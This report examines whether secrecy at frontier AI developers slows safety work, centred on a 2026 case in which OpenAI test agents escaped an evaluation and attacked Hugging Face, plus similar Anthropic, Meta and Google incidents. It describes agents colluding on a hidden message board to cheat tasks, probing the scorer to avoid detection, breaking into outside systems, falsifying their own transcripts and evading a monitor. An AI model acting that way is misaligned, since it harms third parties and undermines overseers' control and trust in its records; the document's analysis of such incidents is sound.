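# Open-source safety work at frontier AI developers, and whether secrecy keeps safety problems from being solved

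## What is meant by open-source safety work and by secrecy

Open-source safety work means tools, data and methods for making AI systems safer or more secure, released under a licence that lets anyone inspect, use and change them. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, differ widely in how much of this work they share. This report covers which of them share it and whether the difference matters for safety.

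In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. Agents are models that plan and carry out many steps on a computer by themselves. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' full records, and the chipmaker Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to produce shared security tools. People use "openness" to describe both publishing the records of a failure and sharing security software, which are very different things.

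### Four meanings of "open"

Open-source safety tools are programs and datasets for protective tasks such as scanning code for flaws, testing a model for deception or monitoring an agent's actions. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), by Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian, quotes the alliance's aim to "build and share open tools that promote responsible use of and trust in AI". A company can publish such a tool while keeping its models closed. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, which puts a model through simulated conversations and scores its conduct, but kept its own Claude models closed. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) describes Anthropic as the industry's clearest public sceptic of open weights at the frontier.

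A model's weights are the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine its output. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download and run the model without asking permission. Willison recounts on his blog that Hugging Face's staff, while investigating the July attack, ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model under the permissive MIT licence, on their own machines. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service; Fierce Network's *Open-weight AI vs. open-source AI* gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples. The same company can have both kinds of model, and OpenAI has published open-weight models too. According to Centrum.cz's *Otevřené modely AI nikdo nevypne, varuje Anthropic*, OpenAI concedes in the documentation for these models that it cannot take access back from people who have already downloaded a copy.

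Being open source in the strict sense requires more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* also requires a developer to release the software that built the dataset, the software that trained the model, and all the training data that it can legally share. Volunteers who tested the definition found that a handful of models met it, including Pythia and OLMo. They found that Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok did not, because they lacked required components, had incompatible licence terms, or both. The definition sets no safety conditions, so a developer could meet it without ever running a safety test.

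A third kind of openness is published research, which includes papers, test results, and the "system cards" in which developers describe how they tested a new model. In 2025 OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with its models' scores on four kinds of test (harmful content, resistance to prompts that try to defeat the safety training, factual errors, and obedience to the right source of instructions). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes the page, which published results for closed models without releasing the models themselves. xAI, by contrast, published the weights of its first Grok model in 2024 but, Tom's Guide notes, missed its own deadline for a safety report on Grok in 2025.

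The last of the four is public disclosure of incidents. An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside its authorised limits in a way that could have caused harm. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers report "near misses" as well as injuries and damage. They note that the AI Incident Database, which had more than 2,000 reports at the time, covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. An agent that escapes a test environment without doing damage would not appear there.

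OpenAI disclosed its July incident but made nothing else public. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model that nobody outside the company can download. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, investigated the incident and published a long report but kept its prompts and code private, as Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, acknowledges in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.

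### Degrees of secrecy about an incident

Secrecy also comes in degrees, and the July attack illustrates most of them. People inside OpenAI first learned of the behaviour behind the attack in May, and the fullest public accounts appeared at the end of August.

1. One team knows. By 26 May, according to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, the models under test had reached the open internet and an internal team had noticed. The agents had also improvised a message board inside OpenAI's software storage system. When their traffic brought that system down in early July, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board, as Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* relates.
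2. The company knows, in the sense that people with the authority to stop the work understand what has happened. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI realised that its agents had broken into Hugging Face only some days after the intrusion of 11–13 July.
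3. The victim knows. OpenAI reportedly first contacted Hugging Face about the matter on or around 20 July, a date that Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’* takes from Reuters.
4. A regulator, a rival company or some other chosen recipient knows. Giving information to such a recipient and to nobody else is confidential reporting.
5. The public has a summary. OpenAI (2026) put out its first notice on 21 July. Three days later, Fortune (2026) observed, neither company had given the exact date of the attack. The August reports filled in a great deal, though the headline of Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still promised readers a list of what OpenAI had not disclosed.
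6. The public has the transcripts. A transcript, or trace, is the step-by-step record of what an agent wrote, reasoned and did. Delangue asked for these on 25 July, in a post that The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’* quotes, "so the entire research community can study what happened". With them, as TechSpot puts his reasoning, researchers would not have to rely on a company's summary.

Knowledge does not always spread in this order. Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own detection system, alerted the FBI and published a notice on 16 July, before OpenAI had worked out whose agents were responsible. Some of what looks like secrecy in May and June seems to have been ignorance, because the people dealing with the message board's effects were not the people who had seen it. Publication rules don't directly address that kind of gap.

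The list also ranks audiences, not amounts of information. A regulator could have every transcript while the public gets one page. Kolt and colleagues propose different disclosures for different audiences. Developers would tell governments in detail how they train and use their models. They would send reports of incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards to governments, independent experts and those rival developers that report in turn. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, an older compromise from computer security, varies the timing. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes after a repair or a deadline. Both arrangements respond to information hazards, the risks of spreading true information, such as a working method of attack.

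### Three claims about secrecy

Critics of secrecy tend to slide between three claims of quite different strength:

1. Companies cannot solve safety problems in secret.
2. Companies solve safety problems more slowly in secret.
3. When a company works in secret, outsiders cannot check that it has solved them.

Few people explicitly claim that a closed company can never fix a safety problem. Delangue comes close. At a WIRED event in Miami on 5 November 2026, according to IT之家's *Hugging Face CEO 称 AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车*, he put the chance of AI causing human extinction close to zero and said the main risk came from a few companies building frontier models behind closed doors. He proposed letting many more developers build, inspect and improve models in public. He has a commercial interest in this, since his company's business is hosting open models. But he was talking about where danger comes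 from, which falls short of saying that a closed company can never fix a fault.

One clear case of a developer finding a real safety problem, fixing it, and telling nobody until afterwards would refute the claim that secrecy keeps safety problems from being solved. Outsiders learn of such cases only if the developer later describes them, whereas secret failures come to light when an agent turns up on somebody else's servers. The public record therefore makes secret work look worse than it is, by an amount that nobody outside can estimate. Evidence for the claim would have to show a problem that stayed unsolved inside a company with the time, staff and will to solve it, and that outsiders then solved once they had the facts.

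What happened at OpenAI in the spring may be weaker evidence of that kind than it first appears. The company blocked the agents' internet access in May, but through June they kept finding new ways out. OpenAI wrote, in a passage that Metz and Stone quote, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If it is right, better communication inside the company might have been enough, and the episode is evidence against slow management more than against secrecy.

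The claim that secrecy slows safety work is more plausible, and Cotra gives the most developed argument for it. She argues that industry-wide safety standards require each company to know what the others do in enough detail to copy it and test whether it works on its own systems. Competition and the law make it hard to share such detail privately. A confidential programme between laboratories is possible in theory, but she writes that attempts at one have run into great difficulty. Researchers therefore learn about rival companies' methods mainly from what those companies publish, which usually lacks the practical detail they need. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on AI research, adds that the laboratories build such complex systems so quickly that they cannot keep up with them, and would benefit from more people examining them.

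Evidence on whether secrecy delays solutions includes how long developers took to fix a problem after first seeing it, whether a second developer suffered the same failure after the first had seen it, and whether outsiders given the material found something insiders had missed. Each answer needs a comparison with confidential reporting, because if a private warning reaches rivals as quickly as a public one, the delay is no argument for publishing. Some knowledge also spreads informally. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote after the July attack of an "open secret among AI developers" about incidents of this kind. Rivals may learn from a rumour that a type of failure exists, but the rumour is unlikely to include enough detail to help them prevent it. Publication can also cause delay if attackers copy a method before anyone has fixed the vulnerability, so the claim is partly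 about when to publish, not only whether to.

The claim about checking is close to a truism where secrecy is total. People disagree about how much outsiders must see, and which outsiders. In Observer's *Why Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue Turned Down Half a Billion Dollars*, Delangue says that everyone should be able to examine the technology and not have to take a handful of laboratories at their word. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on safety tests has merely learned to do well on the tests. Even a sincere company could therefore wrongly believe it had solved a problem. Outside scientists who can read the evidence can also judge the evaluators, and notice if a company has hired friendly ones.

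One can test this claim by looking at what the outsiders could access and what they were free to publish. OpenAI let three researchers into its offices for a few days and limited their study to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The visit led to METR's 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which gives readers a good deal of material for judging that week. For the warning signs of May and June, readers depend mostly on OpenAI's own report, which covers two months in 38 pages.

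Longer access comes with its own conditions. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first round of work by embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders with nearly the same access to a developer's systems as an employee. Critics dispute that the access goes that far. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces terms under which one of the four, Apollo Research, will publish its findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The strongest evidence that such checking works would be a published finding that the developer had missed or disputed.

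One of the three claims can be true while another is false. If a company completely fixed a fault on its own but outsiders had no way of knowing, the claim about checking would be true and the claim of impossibility false. The claims also support different remedies. If checking is the only problem, a few trusted evaluators with good access and freedom to publish might solve it. To justify releasing every transcript to everyone, one would also need either a reason to distrust any chosen evaluator or evidence that the wider research community would find problems that a small team cannot.

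### The employees' letter of June 2024

The argument over voluntary disclosure predates the Hugging Face attack. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) that AI companies held much private information about the risks of their systems, with only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They doubted that every company would share it voluntarily. According to TIME, eleven of the thirteen had worked or still worked at OpenAI and the other two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously.

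The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risk, set up an anonymous route for concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, tolerate open criticism, and not punish staff who go public after other routes have failed. They accepted the protection of trade secrets and agreed that staff should use the confidential route first once an adequate one existed. OpenAI replied, in Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, that it already had an anonymous hotline and a board-level safety committee, and that confidentiality kept its technology from malicious actors, including rival states.

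The letter's description of the law is out of date. California, Illinois and New York have since passed AI safety laws. According to Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, most of these laws would fall under a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would bar states from requiring published safety plans or incident reports. The incidents of 2026 reopened the letter's main question, whether companies will tell outsiders about risk when nobody compels them to. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". As Understanding AI's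 *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out, a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it, so the remaining staff can learn little from the denial.

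## The demand for OpenAI's agent transcripts after the Hugging Face attack

In early July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of test problems called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the models without the safeguards that block hacking in its public products, to see what they could do. Agents running on two of the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. The other, an internal research model trained to be unusually persistent, carried out most of the attack.

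According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's site, took full control of at least one of the underlying machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) says that the agents reached only five customer datasets, whose names suggest that they held test problems and solutions.

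Hugging Face noticed first, and OpenAI took another week to work out that its own agents were responsible:

- **11–13 July.** The agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected them and cut off their access on the 13th.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion without naming a culprit, because the company did not know whose model was behind it.
- **17 July.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this a day earlier.)
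- **19 July.** A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about odd activity in the company's research systems. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face.
- **20 July.** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and called Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in, and the companies realised that they were investigating the same attack.
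- **21 July.** OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the break-in the same day it understood what had happened, and told the public the next day. A rule requiring prompt disclosure would have made the break-in public about a day sooner, since the rest of the delay was because OpenAI did not yet know what had happened.

### What Delangue and others asked for

On 24 July Delangue announced that he was flying to San Francisco, and OpenAI later confirmed that the two companies had met. He posted his demands on the 25th. Besides the agents' transcripts, he wanted OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build defences "with the best open and closed models", as The Indian Express quotes him. Jacobs explains in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that OpenAI would have provided access to computers, not cash.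 Delangue justified the demands by saying that the first cyberattack by autonomous agents was unprecedented and called for an unprecedented response.

On the day OpenAI came forward, he said he strongly believed there had been no malice on its part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His request was also narrower than the phrase "radical transparency" might suggest, since Fortune (2026) reports that he asked for redacted transcripts, which would presumably have left out passwords and similar details.

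In the same interview, Delangue wondered why frontier developers weren't routinely reading their agents' logs, which he called "101 of agent monitoring". This is in slight tension with his main demand. If a developer could catch such behaviour by reading records it already has, then part of the problem calls for diligence inside the company and doesn't require outside researchers.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, had a narrower, more technical interest. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened* (Forlini, 2026) reports his two main questions. He asked whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking or whether there had been "value drift" between it and its subagents, meaning that the subagents had ended up pursuing something it had not intended. He also asked how the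 agent had justified its behaviour to itself. Answering either question requires the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI had and which a log of network traffic doesn't show.

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, wanted more detail for a different purpose. She asked for an industry-wide view of how companies use their own AI internally, beyond the tests they run before releasing a product. A transcript of a single incident would contribute only a little to that. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety research group Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 points for OpenAI to explore, including whether the two models had colluded. He later had the chance to investigate that himself.

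### The reply that the test environment was at fault

Some security researchers replied that the attack resulted from human error in configuring the test environment. Jacobs observes that, if they are right, the case for a large industry-wide response is less clear. The transcripts would also be less informative, because records of how the environment was set up and maintained would explain more about the failure than records of what the agents did.

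Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, made a harsher version of this argument. She used to be a safety engineer at OpenAI, and she blamed the company for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of rogue agents is convenient for OpenAI because it shifts responsibility to the software and makes the product sound powerful.

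OpenAI's account partly contradicts the simple version. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI wrote that the test gave the models no direct internet access and that they had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. But a good deal in the technical report supports Khlaaf. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator control of a piece of internal software and took it offline. OpenAI made repairs over two days and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the public internet on 8 July.

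I think the engineering explanation is right as far as it goes, but weak containment only explains why the agents *could* leave.

It does not explain why hundreds of the agents joined an attack that they recognised as outside their assignment. OpenAI's report also points to a cause in training, since the research model learned its habits while agents could reach the internet and leave each other messages, neither of which OpenAI had intended. Transcripts are directly relevant to both the agents' choices and the habits behind them. If Khlaaf is right about the engineering, outsiders would also need records of the test configuration and of the decisions by staff who let the tests run.

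### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded to Delangue by repeating what it had already told reporters, that its review was continuing and it would publish a technical report. Jacobs wrote that, at the end of July, the company had not publicly agreed to release the transcripts or provide the computing power. It does not appear to have done either since.

OpenAI did offer some similar things. Before Delangue posted his demands, it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. That helps one company's security team, whereas Delangue had asked for resources to support a large community of developers. OpenAI also gave about 1,300 transcripts to three outside researchers, but for intellectual property reasons it let them publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

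Jacobs suggests two reasons for withholding the rest. Full transcripts would probably show in detail how OpenAI's systems behave with their safeguards loosened, though this is a reason to redact them at least as much as to refuse to release them. Publishing them could also lead people to expect transcripts after every later incident, which is more or less what Delangue was hoping for.

### What the public learned from each release

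Before OpenAI came forward, readers had only Hugging Face's notice of 16 July. It described an attack by autonomous agents, more than 17,000 recorded events, and stolen credentials. Hugging Face also wrote that it had analysed the attack with an open-weight model after commercial models refused.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said that the attacker was a combination of its own models. It said it had been testing their hacking ability, with their tendency to refuse such tasks reduced, and that they had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. The statement did not include the dates of the attack, the number of agents or which controls had failed.

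OpenAI updated the page a week later. It had originally described the more capable model as "pre-release", but now said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident.

On 27 July, Hugging Face became the first to publish a detailed chronology of the attack. The company had recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, according to the text skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks these down by day. The busiest was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, more than twice as many as on most of the other days.

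The timeline included lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems, and Willison called it extremely detailed. Adrien Carreira, one of the employees who worked on it, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious while it mapped what it could do. But Hugging Face could see only what the attacker did. It wrote of "an autonomous AI agent", in the singular, and readers didn't learn how many agents had been involved until a month later.

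On 5 August, OpenAI staff revealed in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents had been leaving each other messages for months, and they showed some examples. Many people praised the company's candour, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August mainly added the history before the attack. OpenAI traced it to 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake, and the agent kept looking for a way to do it. Within a week, other agents with similar problems were leaving notes for one another. The report also described the failed repairs of early July and a separate set of intrusions into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until the alert of 19 July. Some of these intrusions involved another internal model, from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's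 next major model.

The trouble was concentrated in the hardest tasks. Forlini points out that the most difficult 22% of tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. She also notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, and that the report contains no code and omits the alarming examples of agents' messages that staff had already shown at Black Hat.

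### The METR and Redwood investigation

METR published its own report the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Greenblatt, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which was two days long, and invited them back after their early drafts raised questions about the data. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

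The first batch of data contained about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit, the researchers had 1,196 more, some of them duplicates. These covered nearly every agent that had used the main message board in the week of the attack, and 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers also pieced together more than 70,000 messages and files from 1.2 million board entries. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away.

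OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but about 1,200 used the board, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they worked together to find a way to cheat. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

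METR's account of the motive differs from the one OpenAI gave on 21 July. Within hours of finding each other, and well before they attacked Hugging Face, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They searched for information about how the automated scorer worked, in case it read their transcripts and failed them for cheating. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

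The report largely answers Schulman. No single agent was in charge at the start, but one emerged that handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed work on to others. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, but justified carrying on because their task was impossible and their peers were already taking part. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI to the coordination, and none did.

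Anyone who received the full set of transcripts would have to allow that parts of it might be false. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% made a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

The researchers acknowledged the limits of their work. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, including one OpenAI had added. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's planned fixes. In an earlier proposal, summarised by The Decoder, METR had argued that a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and might take weeks or months.

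OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the engagement. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. That seems a drawback of relying on voluntary access, even though METR stands by its findings.

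Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, so the researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. These problems are perhaps the best practical argument for Delangue's request, since more readers could have checked more of the material by hand. He also seems right to have asked for computing power along with the transcripts, since few academic groups could spend $400,000 on reading them.

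### Which claim about secrecy the case supports

OpenAI's statement of 21 July quotes Delangue as saying the incident proved that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". The attack does not prove that much. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the culprit by privately comparing their findings, and OpenAI made its repairs itself. The repairs of early July failed within days, but nothing in the record shows that outsiders would have prevented this or that the later repairs will also fail.

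In Miami in November 2026, Delangue again blamed secrecy and called for many more developers to build models in public. The July attack supports only his criticism of secrecy. It came from a model that only a small number of OpenAI's staff could use, so outsiders had no chance to notice its behavior beforehand. But if many more developers were building models like it, there would be many more test environments for agents to escape from.

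There is better evidence that secrecy slows safety work. After the news broke, Anthropic searched its own records and found three unrelated incidents it had missed. A public notice was enough to prompt that search, without any transcripts. Outsiders also found things the companies had not. On 25 September, eight people published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a redacted reconstruction based on traces the agents had left on public websites. It drew on a list of links that Hugging Face had not known about. Still, it's hard to say how much time openness would have saved. The most damaging delay, from May to July, arose because people inside OpenAI did not tell each other what they had seen.

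The claim about checking is the best supported. For five weeks the public had OpenAI's explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face but could not test it. Three outsiders then read the transcripts and reached a different conclusion, though there is no reason to think OpenAI had been insincere. Confidential access was enough for that correction, so the case supports giving independent investigators access more clearly than it supports publishing everything. But METR's agreement did not extend to the repairs. To judge whether those will hold, the public has OpenAI's description of them and its statement that CrowdStrike, a security firm it hired, validated its key findings.

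## Incidents that companies found or disclosed late

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into outside organisations in 2026. Nearly all of these cases trace back to Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv that builds and runs hacking exercises developers use to judge how dangerous a model is before release. In a typical exercise, known as capture the flag, a model has to find hidden information on the computers of an invented company. Some of Irregular's test environments were mistakenly connected to the internet, and in a small fraction of runs the models attacked real organisations. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, one of the invented companies also happened to share its name with a real website.

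OpenAI's models were also involved in an Irregular case, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Another OpenAI agent, while researching public medical spending, got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Incident | Happened | Developer learned | Victim learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three) | 30 July |
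| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Not stated | September |
| OpenAI, in an Irregular test | Not stated | 29 July | Not stated | Early August |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August |
| Google | May | End of July | Not stated | 18 September |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |

These delays include both the time a developer took to notice an incident and the time it then took to tell anyone. Anthropic took up to four months to notice its first three incidents and then published within a week. Google took two to three months to learn of its own and then said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. Requiring companies to publish what they know would directly shorten only the time between discovery and disclosure.

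### How OpenAI's disclosure set off other searches

In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted, a former OpenAI safety researcher argues that companies that hide frightening incidents deprive everyone of the knowledge needed to prevent worse ones. The essay's best evidence is that Anthropic and Meta did not notice their own incidents until OpenAI's became public. The author is campaigning for companies to commit to disclosure, so readers may want to check this account against what the companies themselves have published.

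According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began a review on 23 July in response to OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. They searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and stopped all hacking evaluations the same day. By the 24th they had found six runs, across three Claude models, in which Claude had broken into three organisations in total. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Without OpenAI's announcement, the break-ins would probably have stayed unknown for much longer.

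There is less evidence about Meta's incident. The technology news site The Information broke the story, Fortune (2026) reported. Meta then confirmed the incident on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta's spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta would not give further details of what its model had done, according to an NPR segment carried by WUWM (2026).

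Meta may well have learned of the incident from Irregular rather than from its own search. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports an Irregular spokesperson as saying that the firm notified all the relevant developers in late July. On 7 August, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking when and how the company first detected the incident and when it told the victim. The table lacks both dates. The essay's claim about Meta is probably right on timing, but nothing Meta has said shows that OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look.

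The warning spread privately after Anthropic's search. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website during a test, and Google heard about its own incidents by the end of the month. OpenAI's announcement therefore seems to have led the company to learn, within eight days, of another break-in by its own models.

OpenAI already knew by the time Anthropic published on 30 July, so only the first step in this chain relied on a public notice. A phone call from OpenAI to Anthropic might have worked just as well, but a public notice can reach companies that its author would never have thought to warn. OpenAI had no particular reason to call Anthropic, because OpenAI's agents had escaped through an unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's models had used a connection that somebody had left open.

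Anthropic found its fourth incident late because the AI agent that searched the records for its July review missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. According to Anthropic, the incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That makes it the earliest of the Irregular cases with a known date. If somebody had caught it at the time, Irregular might have closed its open connections before the break-ins of April and May.

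Anthropic made this discovery because it was preparing to give an outside evaluator confidential access, so the case supports that kind of openness more than publication. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

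Anthropic also used details from OpenAI's disclosures in its own research, which it described on 31 August. It deliberately trained a model on tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated companies. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for publishing the details. This is a small example of the detailed sharing between rivals that Cotra argued for.

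### An illustrative example with five companies

A hypothetical example shows how much time a warning could save. Suppose five companies share a flaw, and each has a 20% chance per month of noticing it alone. On average, each company would take 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 months to notice it.

The last of the five companies to notice the flaw takes much longer, about eleven months on average, because the chance that all five have noticed by the end of month *k* is (1 − 0.8^*k*)^5. The first takes only about a month and a half on average, because the chance that at least one of the five notices in a given month is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If that company publishes at once, the other four can look for the flaw immediately, and if they all find it, the slowest saves about nine months.

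Most of that saving depends on the companies noticing problems independently. If all five always notice in the same month, perhaps because they use the same monitoring software, publication warns nobody and the average wait is five months either way.

Publication saves less time if the other companies search poorly. Suppose each search has only a 50% chance of finding the flaw, and a company whose search fails goes back to its old 20% chance a month of finding it. The slowest company then takes nearly eight months on average, and publication saves about three months instead of nine. This is a realistic worry, since Anthropic's first search missed one of four incidents. But a company that is hardly looking has a monthly chance well below 20%, so it would gain more from a warning.

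The example also assumes that publication does not help attackers in the meantime. A private message to the other four companies would save just as much time if the finder knew whom to tell. Irregular knew whom to tell because the affected developers were its customers.

### Why the developers had not noticed

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that before July it generally ran automated checks on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests had finished. The company had worked hard to secure its own systems that spring, but it acknowledged that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other firms. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for the tests, which typically used the internet.

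These incidents are also hard to spot. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security alarms don't help much, because the hacking that the exercise requires also sets them off. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec responded to this explanation by saying that spotting such incidents was essentially Irregular's job.

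Published records can help people build better monitors, although no disclosure rule would have made anyone read the transcripts. Anthropic released the transcript of its most worrying incident, in which code written by the model Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems. Delangue had asked OpenAI for this kind of record. Anthropic held back the transcripts of the other incidents in July to protect the organisations affected.

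Anthropic also used the incidents to test its monitors. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitoring system, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the system treated this as true. Outside researchers can now check whether their monitors make the same mistake.

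Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the main fault was in the test setup rather than the models' values or conduct. It based this largely on the models' written statements that their surroundings were simulated.

For a later assessment, researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model still took harmful actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards finishing the task. In July it wrote that one model, Claude Opus 4.7, had gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In September it disclosed that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

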